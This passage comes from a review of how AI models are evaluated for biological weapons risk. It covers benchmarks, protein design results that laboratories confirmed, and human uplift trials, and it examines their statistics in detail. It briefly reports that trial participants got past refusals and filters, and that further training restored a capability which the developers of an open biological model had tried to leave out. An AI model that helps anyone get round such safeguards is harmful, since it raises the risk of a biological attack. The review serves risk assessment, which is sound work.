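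In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could supply that skill. They first asked seven leading models which tool suits which job. Many scored around 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein, but all did worse when they had to work out which function a research scenario called for. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse on the scenarios.

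The researchers then had agents operate two tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. In small exercises, the agents had to navigate the tool's code, recognise what information it needs and carry out a basic operation. Most agents succeeded only some of the time, and their reliability varied with the protein. Failures often came from mistakes in handling data or in working unsupervised. The main findings come from scoring agents against a marking scheme, with no expert score for comparison, so they show that agents are unreliable but not whether a biologist new to the tool would do better.

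Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the request contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably help, and many models seemed to do worse with it on one task. This is weak evidence against the idea that people with some university biology gain more from AI than beginners do, at least for running software, where the extra detail did not address the agents' mistakes.

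SecureBio's protein-design test, ABLE, covers a longer piece of work, from looking up a protein's structure to generating new sequences and checking the designs. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on every part it did not refuse. It did much worse on GeneBench-Pro, a data-analysis test that uses synthetic data so that each problem has a known answer. OpenAI reported that the model solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting. A model can therefore follow an established workflow very well and still reach the wrong conclusion most of the time when it has to decide how to analyse unfamiliar data.

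### Predicting experiments and simulating a laboratory

Most of the tests described so far have a known route to the answer, which research often lacks. OpenAI has begun to test models on problems without such a route. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models it released in November 2026, includes several new biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out three that OpenAI calls exploratory.

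Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results that were not yet public, from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. Using private results avoids the problem of leaked answers. A model that did well on this test could help researchers decide what is worth testing.

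That secrecy limits the test to only 21 results. If a model predicted 70% of them correctly, the standard error would be the square root of 0.70 × 0.30 / 21, which is 10 percentage points. A rough 95% range would run from 50%, which is chance, to 90%. Reducing the standard error to three points would take about 230 results. Someone flipping a coin would get 15 or more of the 21 right about 4% of the time, so a score of 15 would suggest some real ability, but it would not show that the model is better than one that scored 13.

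Even a standard error of ten points is optimistic, because it assumes that the 21 results are independent. Each academic supplied three on average, and three results from the same line of research may be easy or hard to predict for the same reason. If the correlation within each academic's results were 0.3, the test would provide about as much information as 13 independent results, and the standard error would be nearly 13 points. The score also depends on the mix of outcomes. If experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses, a model that always predicted success would score 71% without any knowledge of biology.

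Asking models for probabilities helps a little. If one model gives a hypothesis a 70% chance and another gives it 99%, both count as right when the experiment supports it, but a scoring rule can distinguish them. The Brier score, a common choice for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if it is not. The 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.49 if it is not, while the 99% forecast gets 0.0001 or 0.98. Scoring probabilities therefore provides more information per result, but it cannot make 21 results representative of biology as a whole.

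EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody can list in advance, so it makes sense to measure creativity on harmless problems. Graders judge the method's novelty separately from its accuracy on results that the model has not seen. This is sensible because a combined score could give the same middling result to a standard method that works and an original one that fails. Accuracy is easy to check, but novelty is a matter of judgement, and a grader has to know the literature well to recognise an old idea under a new name.

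A high score on EUREKA-Bench would fall far short of showing that an agent could come up with a dangerous idea. A prediction problem comes with data, a goal and a quick way to check each attempt, while someone looking for a new threat would start with none of these. The ABC-Bench results suggest that this difference matters, because agents did worst where they had no published method to follow. Two specialists who probed GPT-6.2 Astra also found it weak at combining known ideas into new ones.

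Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone in a simulation. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless proxy organisms and plan a two-stage check of its first findings. In a real laboratory, the project would take several weeks. The model designed the experiment, operated simulated instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, without further guidance once the run started. This test covers far more of the process than any written question and includes recovery from failure, which most other tests leave out.

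In a simulated experiment, the model gives an instruction and software computes the result. In a real laboratory, a sample may be contaminated or mislabelled, and a machine may drift out of adjustment without any error message. Simulators can include such faults, but only the ones their makers thought of. Simulations also don't test manual skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a related problem with tests based on published figures. Scientists choose clear images for their papers, but everyday results are often ambiguous, so the project built its 100 tasks from raw laboratory data.

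Sequitur's simulation also assumed an advanced, well-funded facility with several resources to support the model. This removes the need to find equipment, money and staff, a need that would stop many would-be attackers. A high score would therefore be better evidence of how far a well-equipped institution could automate its work than of what a novice could do at home. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would worry it, so the test cannot currently rule anything out. A low score could also understate the model's ability, since results on the ABC-Bench robot task were worse in simulation than in reality.

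### Models that work with sequences instead of words

Many of the tools that agents use are AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. A protein model such as ESM3 works with the letters that stand for a protein's building blocks, and a genomic model such as Evo 2 works with the letters of DNA. Others, such as RFdiffusion, produce three-dimensional protein structures. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to Chan and colleagues, and can generate sequences as long as a small genome.

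Question-and-answer tests do not fit such models. Evo 2 cannot read a question about a failed experiment or coach a beginner. It also cannot refuse a request in words, and Chan and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to make chatbots refuse transfer poorly to biological models. Evaluators have to test what these models produce. They can give a model altered versions of a protein, have it rank them by some property, and compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. Or they can have it design something new and then make the design. No biologist can look at thousands of letters and say how a change would affect a protein, so an expert baseline means little here, and the natural comparison is with older software.

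A test of an open model as released can also miss abilities that the model could gain through further training. Anyone who downloads the model can do this training, and Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers partly restored an ability that the developers had tried to leave out. Elicitation for open biological models therefore has to include further training to provide much evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

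When Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, they knew of no published assessment by an outside group of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Their main proposal is that evaluators should test for capabilities instead of working through a list of dangerous pathogens. Biologists increasingly combine parts from different organisms, so an organism's name is an increasingly poor guide to what a piece of research could produce. A list can also make people feel safer than they are, because they stop looking for dangers that are not on it. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to physical organisms, where a clear line is useful.

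For decades, scientists and officials have tried to define which biological research could do serious harm if misused, and they have settled on categories of experiment. Pannu and colleagues derive their candidate capabilities from these categories by asking what an AI model would have to do to make each kind of experiment easier or unnecessary. At the time, laboratory work had fully confirmed only one of their examples. They want developers to run the resulting tests before releasing a model, while there is still time to add protections.

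Since nobody can test for every possible misuse, Pannu and colleagues would start with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and diseases that do not spread can kill many people, but the harm has a limit that a contagious disease lacks. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents. Chan and colleagues agree with the priority and add that predicting a property, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome and producing a viable organism are separate achievements, so a test of one should not be used as a test of the others.

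The capability approach is harder to apply than a list of organisms, which is easy to check. A criterion such as "able to make a virus spread better" needs a definition, a measurement and data. The most direct data would come from dangerous experiments, so evaluators are likely to use proxies here as well.

Pannu and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had not tested combinations of language models, biological models and robots. The risk a biological model poses depends on whether only specialists can run it or an agent can run it for a user who does not understand it. RAND's study and ABLE are early attempts to measure this.

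### When laboratories tested what the models produced

The most direct way to find out whether an AI-made design or plan works is to try it. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes and learned from the results over several rounds of experiments. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original and used a mechanism that OpenAI describes as novel. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) treated this as an opening for AI to play a larger part in experiments. The 79-fold gain depends heavily on how good the original procedure was, so the more informative result is that the model could use laboratory feedback to find an improvement that was not already in the instructions.

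Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported a larger experiment with the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". However, it concerned a single protein. When the team tried twelve others, a common detection method picked up only six, The Decoder noted, and people still had to handle materials and help improve the procedures.

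In both projects the models improved a process, but in November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its models could design the molecules themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes designs that the models produced through reasoning and code, without the specialised biology software that protein designers normally use. The protein company Onava tested the designs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for three sets of designs.

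| What the model designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound their target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding regions for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New versions of fragments from five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The new small proteins were the hardest of the three sets to design, because the other two began with antibodies that already bound their targets. They also relied the most on other models. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialised models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the 10.9% success rate is that of the combined system. At least one design worked for each of the five targets, so the result does not depend on a single easy target.

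The original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of its designs bound. With 322 designs, the standard error of OpenAI's figure is about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two projects were not run side by side under the same conditions, and some targets are much easier than others. The only fairer comparison is computational. On MotifBench, a benchmark for protein design, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion (27.8%), while a newer internal OpenAI model scored well above it (43.7%). Nobody has yet tested the internal model's designs from that benchmark in a laboratory.

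For risk assessment, the gap between 11% and 19% matters less than the fact that a general-purpose model can do this at all. Chan and colleagues note that Claude has also designed new binding proteins that worked in the laboratory. The physics of how proteins bind is the same whatever the designer's purpose, so the models' success with harmless designs removes the reassurance that failure would have given.

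These binding results do not show that a harmful design would work. Binding is a single property, and a laboratory can measure it in hundreds of candidates at modest cost. A dangerous organism would need several properties together, and a change that improves one can spoil another. For illustration, if a design had to meet three independent requirements, each with the 10.9% success rate of the small proteins, about one design in 770 would meet all three. The true rate could be higher or lower, because real properties are not independent and some are much harder to design than others.

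The models would also have less data to learn from. Pannu and colleagues describe a shortage of data on what biological molecules do, as opposed to their sequences and structures, and regard it as a barrier to more capable models. OpenAI's two process-improvement projects made up for such gaps by running experiments, tens of thousands in the Ginkgo case, and feeding back the results. Someone trying to design a pathogen would need comparable feedback, which would require dangerous experiments, a suitable laboratory and a good deal of time, during which they could be caught.

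The closest published work on whole organisms involves viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for such viruses, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues call the sequences substantially new, but also cite a later analysis that found the workable genomes were close to known ones. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. The lack of such a study offers limited reassurance, because responsible scientists would not run the experiment and anyone else would be unlikely to publish it.

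## Studies of people using AI on written biology tasks

Uplift studies on written tasks score people's answers rather than a model's. People with AI and people with only the internet do the same task, such as answering questions, writing a laboratory plan or producing a computer file, but nobody carries out the work that the answers describe.

Some of these studies use questions with known answers and score participants by the share they get right. Others ask for an open-ended plan, which specialists grade against a rubric that lists what a good plan should contain and how many points each item is worth. A rubric score depends heavily on the choice of items and points.

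Comparing people who have access to AI with people who don't can show that access raised scores, but not whether the participants contributed anything. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer will seem to have gained as much as someone who learned from it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. They also reviewed the AI companies' own studies and found small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

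### The early studies

The two best-known studies of 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are far behind current ones. In RAND's study, 36 participants in teams of three planned a fictional biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots, with four teams using each. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The participants used public versions of the chatbots and ran into refusals, so the study tested the models and their safeguards together.

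OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for a study of GPT-4, and gave about half of each group access to the model. On a ten-point scale, experts with access scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out real effects of that size. If individual experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, a study would need about 80 experts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.88, and OpenAI had about 25.

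In a small test that the biologist Kevin Esvelt reported in 2025, trained biologists with access to AI scored slightly lower than those without it, partly because false statements from the models misled them, though the difference could also have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating such results as evidence of safety. They want researchers to set a limit in advance and show that any effect falls below it, which requires many more participants than failing to find a difference does.

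### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The study by Zhang and colleagues, which the data company Scale AI and SecureBio published in February 2026, gave participants much more time and a choice of several models. It used eight sets of tasks: the VCT, the MBCT, the HPCT, World-Class Biology, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test covering many subjects) and Long-Form Virology (a six-part design exercise).

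Ten people answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Nine of them, including graduates in English and film, had no science or engineering background, and the tenth was studying computer science. Another 47 people, who had a science or engineering background and could program in Python, took the coding and long-form tasks. Each of them worked either with AI or without it, usually on one task. The time limit was 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question and 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Participants with AI could switch freely between leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

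The plan called for nearly 400 answers to the written questions, all from the same ten people. Alternating the conditions made sense with so few participants because it compares each person with themselves. But 400 answers from ten people provide much less evidence about novices in general than 400 answers from 400 people would. The participants also described their own backgrounds, and one, working without AI, mentioned drawing on past laboratory experience.

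Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight task sets. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. On the HPCT they scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0%, and on the VCT 27.7% against 22.2%. The experts scored higher on the MBCT, with 32.5% against 25.3%. However, besides having AI, the novices had at least three times as long per question as the experts, and it is unclear how the experts would have done with 90 minutes.

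The count of seven out of eight does not show that both groups scored zero on one of ABC-Bench's three tasks, which was about screening DNA orders. Participants with AI did much better than those without it on the other two.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

According to the study's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 also only makes sense as an odds ratio, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5.

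The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- with AI: 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.9. The difference from 4.16 is probably due to rounding, since accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would give an odds ratio of about 4.15. The ratio of the two accuracies, which medical researchers call a risk ratio, is 0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4 with the rounded figures and 3.6 with 4.8% and 17.3%.

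The same conversion applies to the interval. If accuracy without AI was 5%, an odds ratio of 2.63 corresponds to 12% accuracy with AI, and an odds ratio of 6.87 corresponds to 27%. So the data are consistent with accuracy being about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with AI as without it, before allowing for uncertainty about the 5%.

Statisticians use odds ratios partly because odds can always be multiplied, whereas an accuracy of 50% cannot rise 3.5 times, since nobody can score 175%. But readers can mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies. The two ratios are close when both accuracies are low and differ greatly when they are high. Every row below has an odds ratio of 4.16.

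| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Ratio of accuracies | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 |
| 25% | 58% | 2.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 | 14 |

The choice of measure even changes which task set shows the most uplift.

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of accuracies | Odds ratio | Gain in percentage points |
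|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 23 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 | 31 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 | 61 |

The rise in accuracy on the VCT was the largest as a factor but the smallest in percentage points. The study's introduction gives the fourfold rise on the HPCT as its most extreme case, although accuracy rose by a larger factor on the VCT.

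The DNA-design task also shows how much a few participants can change a result. Fifteen people took it, and if the marking was all or nothing, the scores are consistent with success by seven of the nine people with AI and one of the six without it. If one more person had failed with AI and one more had succeeded without it, the ratio of the two success rates would have been 2.0 instead of 4.7.

Overall, novices answered about five out of 100 questions correctly without AI and 17 with it. If a project depended on five such answers, each independent of the others, using AI would raise the chance of getting all five right about 450-fold, but only to one in 7,000. That result could accurately be described as either a 450-fold increase or almost certain failure.

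### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the MBCT, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. A participant who copied a strong model's answers could have nearly doubled their MBCT score.

Comparing assisted novices with the best model is a little unfair to the novices. Researchers can identify the best model once the results are in, but participants had to decide which one to trust without seeing the answers, and about half expressed doubts when models disagreed. On the HPCT, assisted novices scored 41.3%, while the average model scored 41.1%. At some point, 83% of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but a beginner who checks a correct answer may end up rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models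 tended to score higher.

Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured problems. But the gap is only about one question in a set of 18, so it could be due to chance. It could also be because some participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

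Given the gap between novices and models, a novice who learned to rely on the model more could score higher on written tasks than these participants did, so the study may underestimate the possible uplift on such tasks. But a person at a laboratory bench can't hand the whole job to the model, and these participants were poor at judging which answers to trust. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI made people both more accurate and more confident, so someone using it could still act on a wrong answer without hesitation.

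The study's evidence that participants easily got past safeguards is weaker than its summary suggests. According to the summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty, but that figure is the share of cases in which an AI model found no complaints about refusals or filters in the participants' notes. Someone who met a refusal and didn't write it down would count as having had no difficulty. The explanation for why AI helped also calls for caution. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised the share of responses containing a major error correction by 37 percentage points, but the range is 6 to 67, and only 17% of the AI group made such a correction even once.

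### The task set without uplift

On Long-Form Virology, participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI probably did not help because everyone received the published paper on which the exercise was based. Finding that paper and recognising its importance would normally be a large part of the work, and AI is good at it. Once participants had the paper, they mainly needed to read it carefully. The models that took the exercise alone, however, had to find the literature themselves.

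This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the uplift measured in other studies also depends on what the control group has. Uplift may vanish if the researchers give that group the key source, and it grows if they choose questions that are hard to search for. A real attacker might or might not find the right paper, and neither version of the test shows which is more realistic.

The exercise was also poorly suited to detecting a large effect. The control group already scored 58.2%, so even perfect scores with AI would have been only 1.7 times as high. Only 15 people took part, and if their scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% range for the effect of AI would run from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of about 18.

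The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, so they marked people on only seven of the ten criteria for the final part, but marked models on all ten. This makes the comparison between people and models unreliable, and so do the zeros given to two of the four models for refusing most or all of the questions. The omission doesn't explain the lack of uplift, because both groups of people had the same faulty instructions.

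### Anthropic's trials with open-ended plans

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has instead had participants write plans. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, they had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Zhang and colleagues criticize such trials for having only eight to ten participants, but note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. Later that year, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 by having biologists with doctorates write a plan for a virology task, and reported an uplift of 1.97 times.

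Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two trials with biologists who had doctorates. In one, they wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that other scientists had already described in print. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with AI scored 0.64 on average, 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, adds that participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors each and that nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, participants constructed scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Specialists working with the model, however, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

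The multiples fell from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.7 while the models improved, but they can't be used to measure progress because the tasks, participants and control scores all changed between trials. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much AI has added in total, but it doesn't show how much a new model adds for someone who already uses last year's model.

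Anthropic's more recent exercises have no group without AI. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes one with a defensive goal. Five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. The specialists' pairs scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other pairs outscored a specialist's pair on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

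Five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five. The exercise could therefore hardly have shown that specialists do better, and the lack of such a result is only weak evidence that they don't.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the next card, published in November, which describes a larger exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or two working days, so the estimate implies that the work went more than seven times as fast. But the graders were guessing about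 work nobody did, and they would probably guess higher for a longer or more polished report. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other 14 did. These are also opinions, and without a control group the exercise could not measure how much time the model saved.

Anthropic says in its September card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. Skipping them saves time and money, but some releases may then have no evidence from uplift trials.

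### What graded writing rewards and leaves out

Graders using a rubric can score only what is written, not whether the writer could carry out the plan, would notice a failed step or could get the materials. Scores may also reflect the quality of the writing, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise them through fluency or length alone. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, though they were slightly less clear. Such differences could affect scores for open-ended plans, though not for multiple-choice questions. A grader who recognises the style will also know which participants had AI, even without being told.

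Partial credit is another problem, because a plan that gets 18 of its 20 necessary steps right may score 90% on a rubric and still fail. Counting critical errors avoids this, but the counts are also difficult to interpret. *Section 2* reports averages of 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was probably noise, since Opus 4.6 is the newer model. If errors occurred independently at these average rates, the chance of a protocol with none would be about 0.14% at 6.6 errors and 1.4% at 4.3. Cutting errors by a third would therefore make success ten times as likely, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably have no successes at either rate.

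Graders also disagree. Anthropic's September card gives the scale on which specialists rate how much a model helps, from 0 for nothing beyond a simple web search to 4 for insights that few experts could provide. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score none of them gave. The scores are also only ranks, so a 2 doesn't mean twice as much help as a 1, and it makes no sense to calculate an uplift multiple from them.

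Participants always know whether they have AI, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and those without it may become discouraged. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report, so discouragement could directly lower scores. Most of those answering written questions received an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. This gave them little reason to persist with a difficult question, though Zhang and colleagues point out that it also gave them little reason to cheat.

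Secret use of AI by the control group has the opposite effect. The researchers logged every request on their own platform but could not see what participants did elsewhere, and even ordinary search engines now offer AI summaries, which the control group had to avoid. When the control score is low, a small amount of cheating substantially lowers the ratio between the two groups' scores. Suppose people score 4% without AI and 17% with it, and one control answer in ten secretly comes from AI. The control group's score rises to 5.3%, and the ratio falls from 4.3 to 3.2.

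### Multiples as thresholds

A company that wants a clear rule might choose a multiple of uplift that it considers too dangerous. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic judged that fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Vaccaro and colleagues also use five as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. They favour the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so people can compare it across tasks.

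Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's has a maximum. The control group in the Opus 4 trial scored 25%, so even a perfect score with AI would have meant only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have reached five. In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, the control group scored 37%, so the maximum was 2.7, and even a model that wrote flawless protocols for everyone would have stayed below the lower of the two thresholds.

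Small changes in the control group's score also have a large effect on the measured uplift. If that group had scored 22% instead of 25% in the Opus 4 trial, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.9 times, above the lower threshold. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would reduce the average by that much.

The uplift multiple depends on the rubric as much as on the participants. If the Opus 4 rubric had 100 points, and average scores were 25 without the model and 63 with it, the uplift would be 2.5 times. Adding 25 points for easy items that everybody gets right would change the scores to 50 and 88 out of 125, an uplift of 1.8 times. Removing ten such points instead would change them to 15 and 53 out of 90, an uplift of 3.5 times, even though the participants' plans are identical in all three cases. Without the rubric or the range of scores, a reader cannot tell whether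 a multiple below the threshold reflects a weak model or a generous marking scheme.

The ratio can't be calculated if nobody in the control group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. That is reasonable for a large study, but in a small one the control group can easily have no successes by chance. If one person in ten could do the task unaided, a control group of eight would have no successes 43% of the time.

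Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed it. If Anthropic published the average scores of both groups, the spread between participants and the maximum possible score, outsiders could work out the ratio, the percentage-point gain and the ceiling. This would not require publishing the dangerous parts of the rubric.

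## Trials with novices in a working laboratory

The only way to find out whether AI helps people carry out a written plan is to test them in a laboratory, and few research groups have done so. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Over three days, each participant had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure in biological research.

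On the first attempt, three people with AI finished and one without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI had finished and three without it. When the researchers analysed the samples, they found the protein in three from the AI group and two from the other group. Depending on the count, the AI group therefore did three times as well, a third better or 50% better, and a single person could have changed any of these figures. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least as well as four to three half the time. Even if all five people with AI had finished, compared with three without it, chance alone would produce such a gap more than a fifth of the time.

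Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a check on whether such research is feasible, and conclude that it is. The study could not measure uplift. It had few participants, and an expert helped those who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Most of the control group could finish the task, which left little room for AI to make a difference. The pilot did reveal a problem that a written test would have missed. In an early version with voice and video, the chatbot often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

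The Los Alamos researchers think uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because participants vary too much for formal tests of statistical significance to make sense. The largest public laboratory trial focused on such tests instead.

### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not typical members of the public, and many would have known the vocabulary.

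An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including those released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' abilities much more than their safeguards. The internet-only group had search engines, videos and textbooks, while filters on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help, and online forums were read-only. Everyone had four hours of training in chatbot use before being assigned to a group.

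The five tasks were accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), production of a harmless virus, and measurement of RNA. Hong and colleagues call the middle three the core sequence because they stand in for the main work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

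The people judging the work did not know which participants had access to AI. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before handing them over. Success depended on instrument readings with fixed thresholds, so fluent writing could not raise a score.

The researchers also registered their main outcome publicly before the trial began, which stopped them from picking whichever outcome looked best afterwards. They registered the detailed statistical plan during the trial, before they knew who was in which group. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also switched to a statistical test that suits small numbers. They made both changes before learning the group assignments, so they could not have steered the result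 towards either group.

### The main result

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, since failing any one would stop a person from making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without AI. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped people complete all three tasks.

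| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

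The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, which means no difference.

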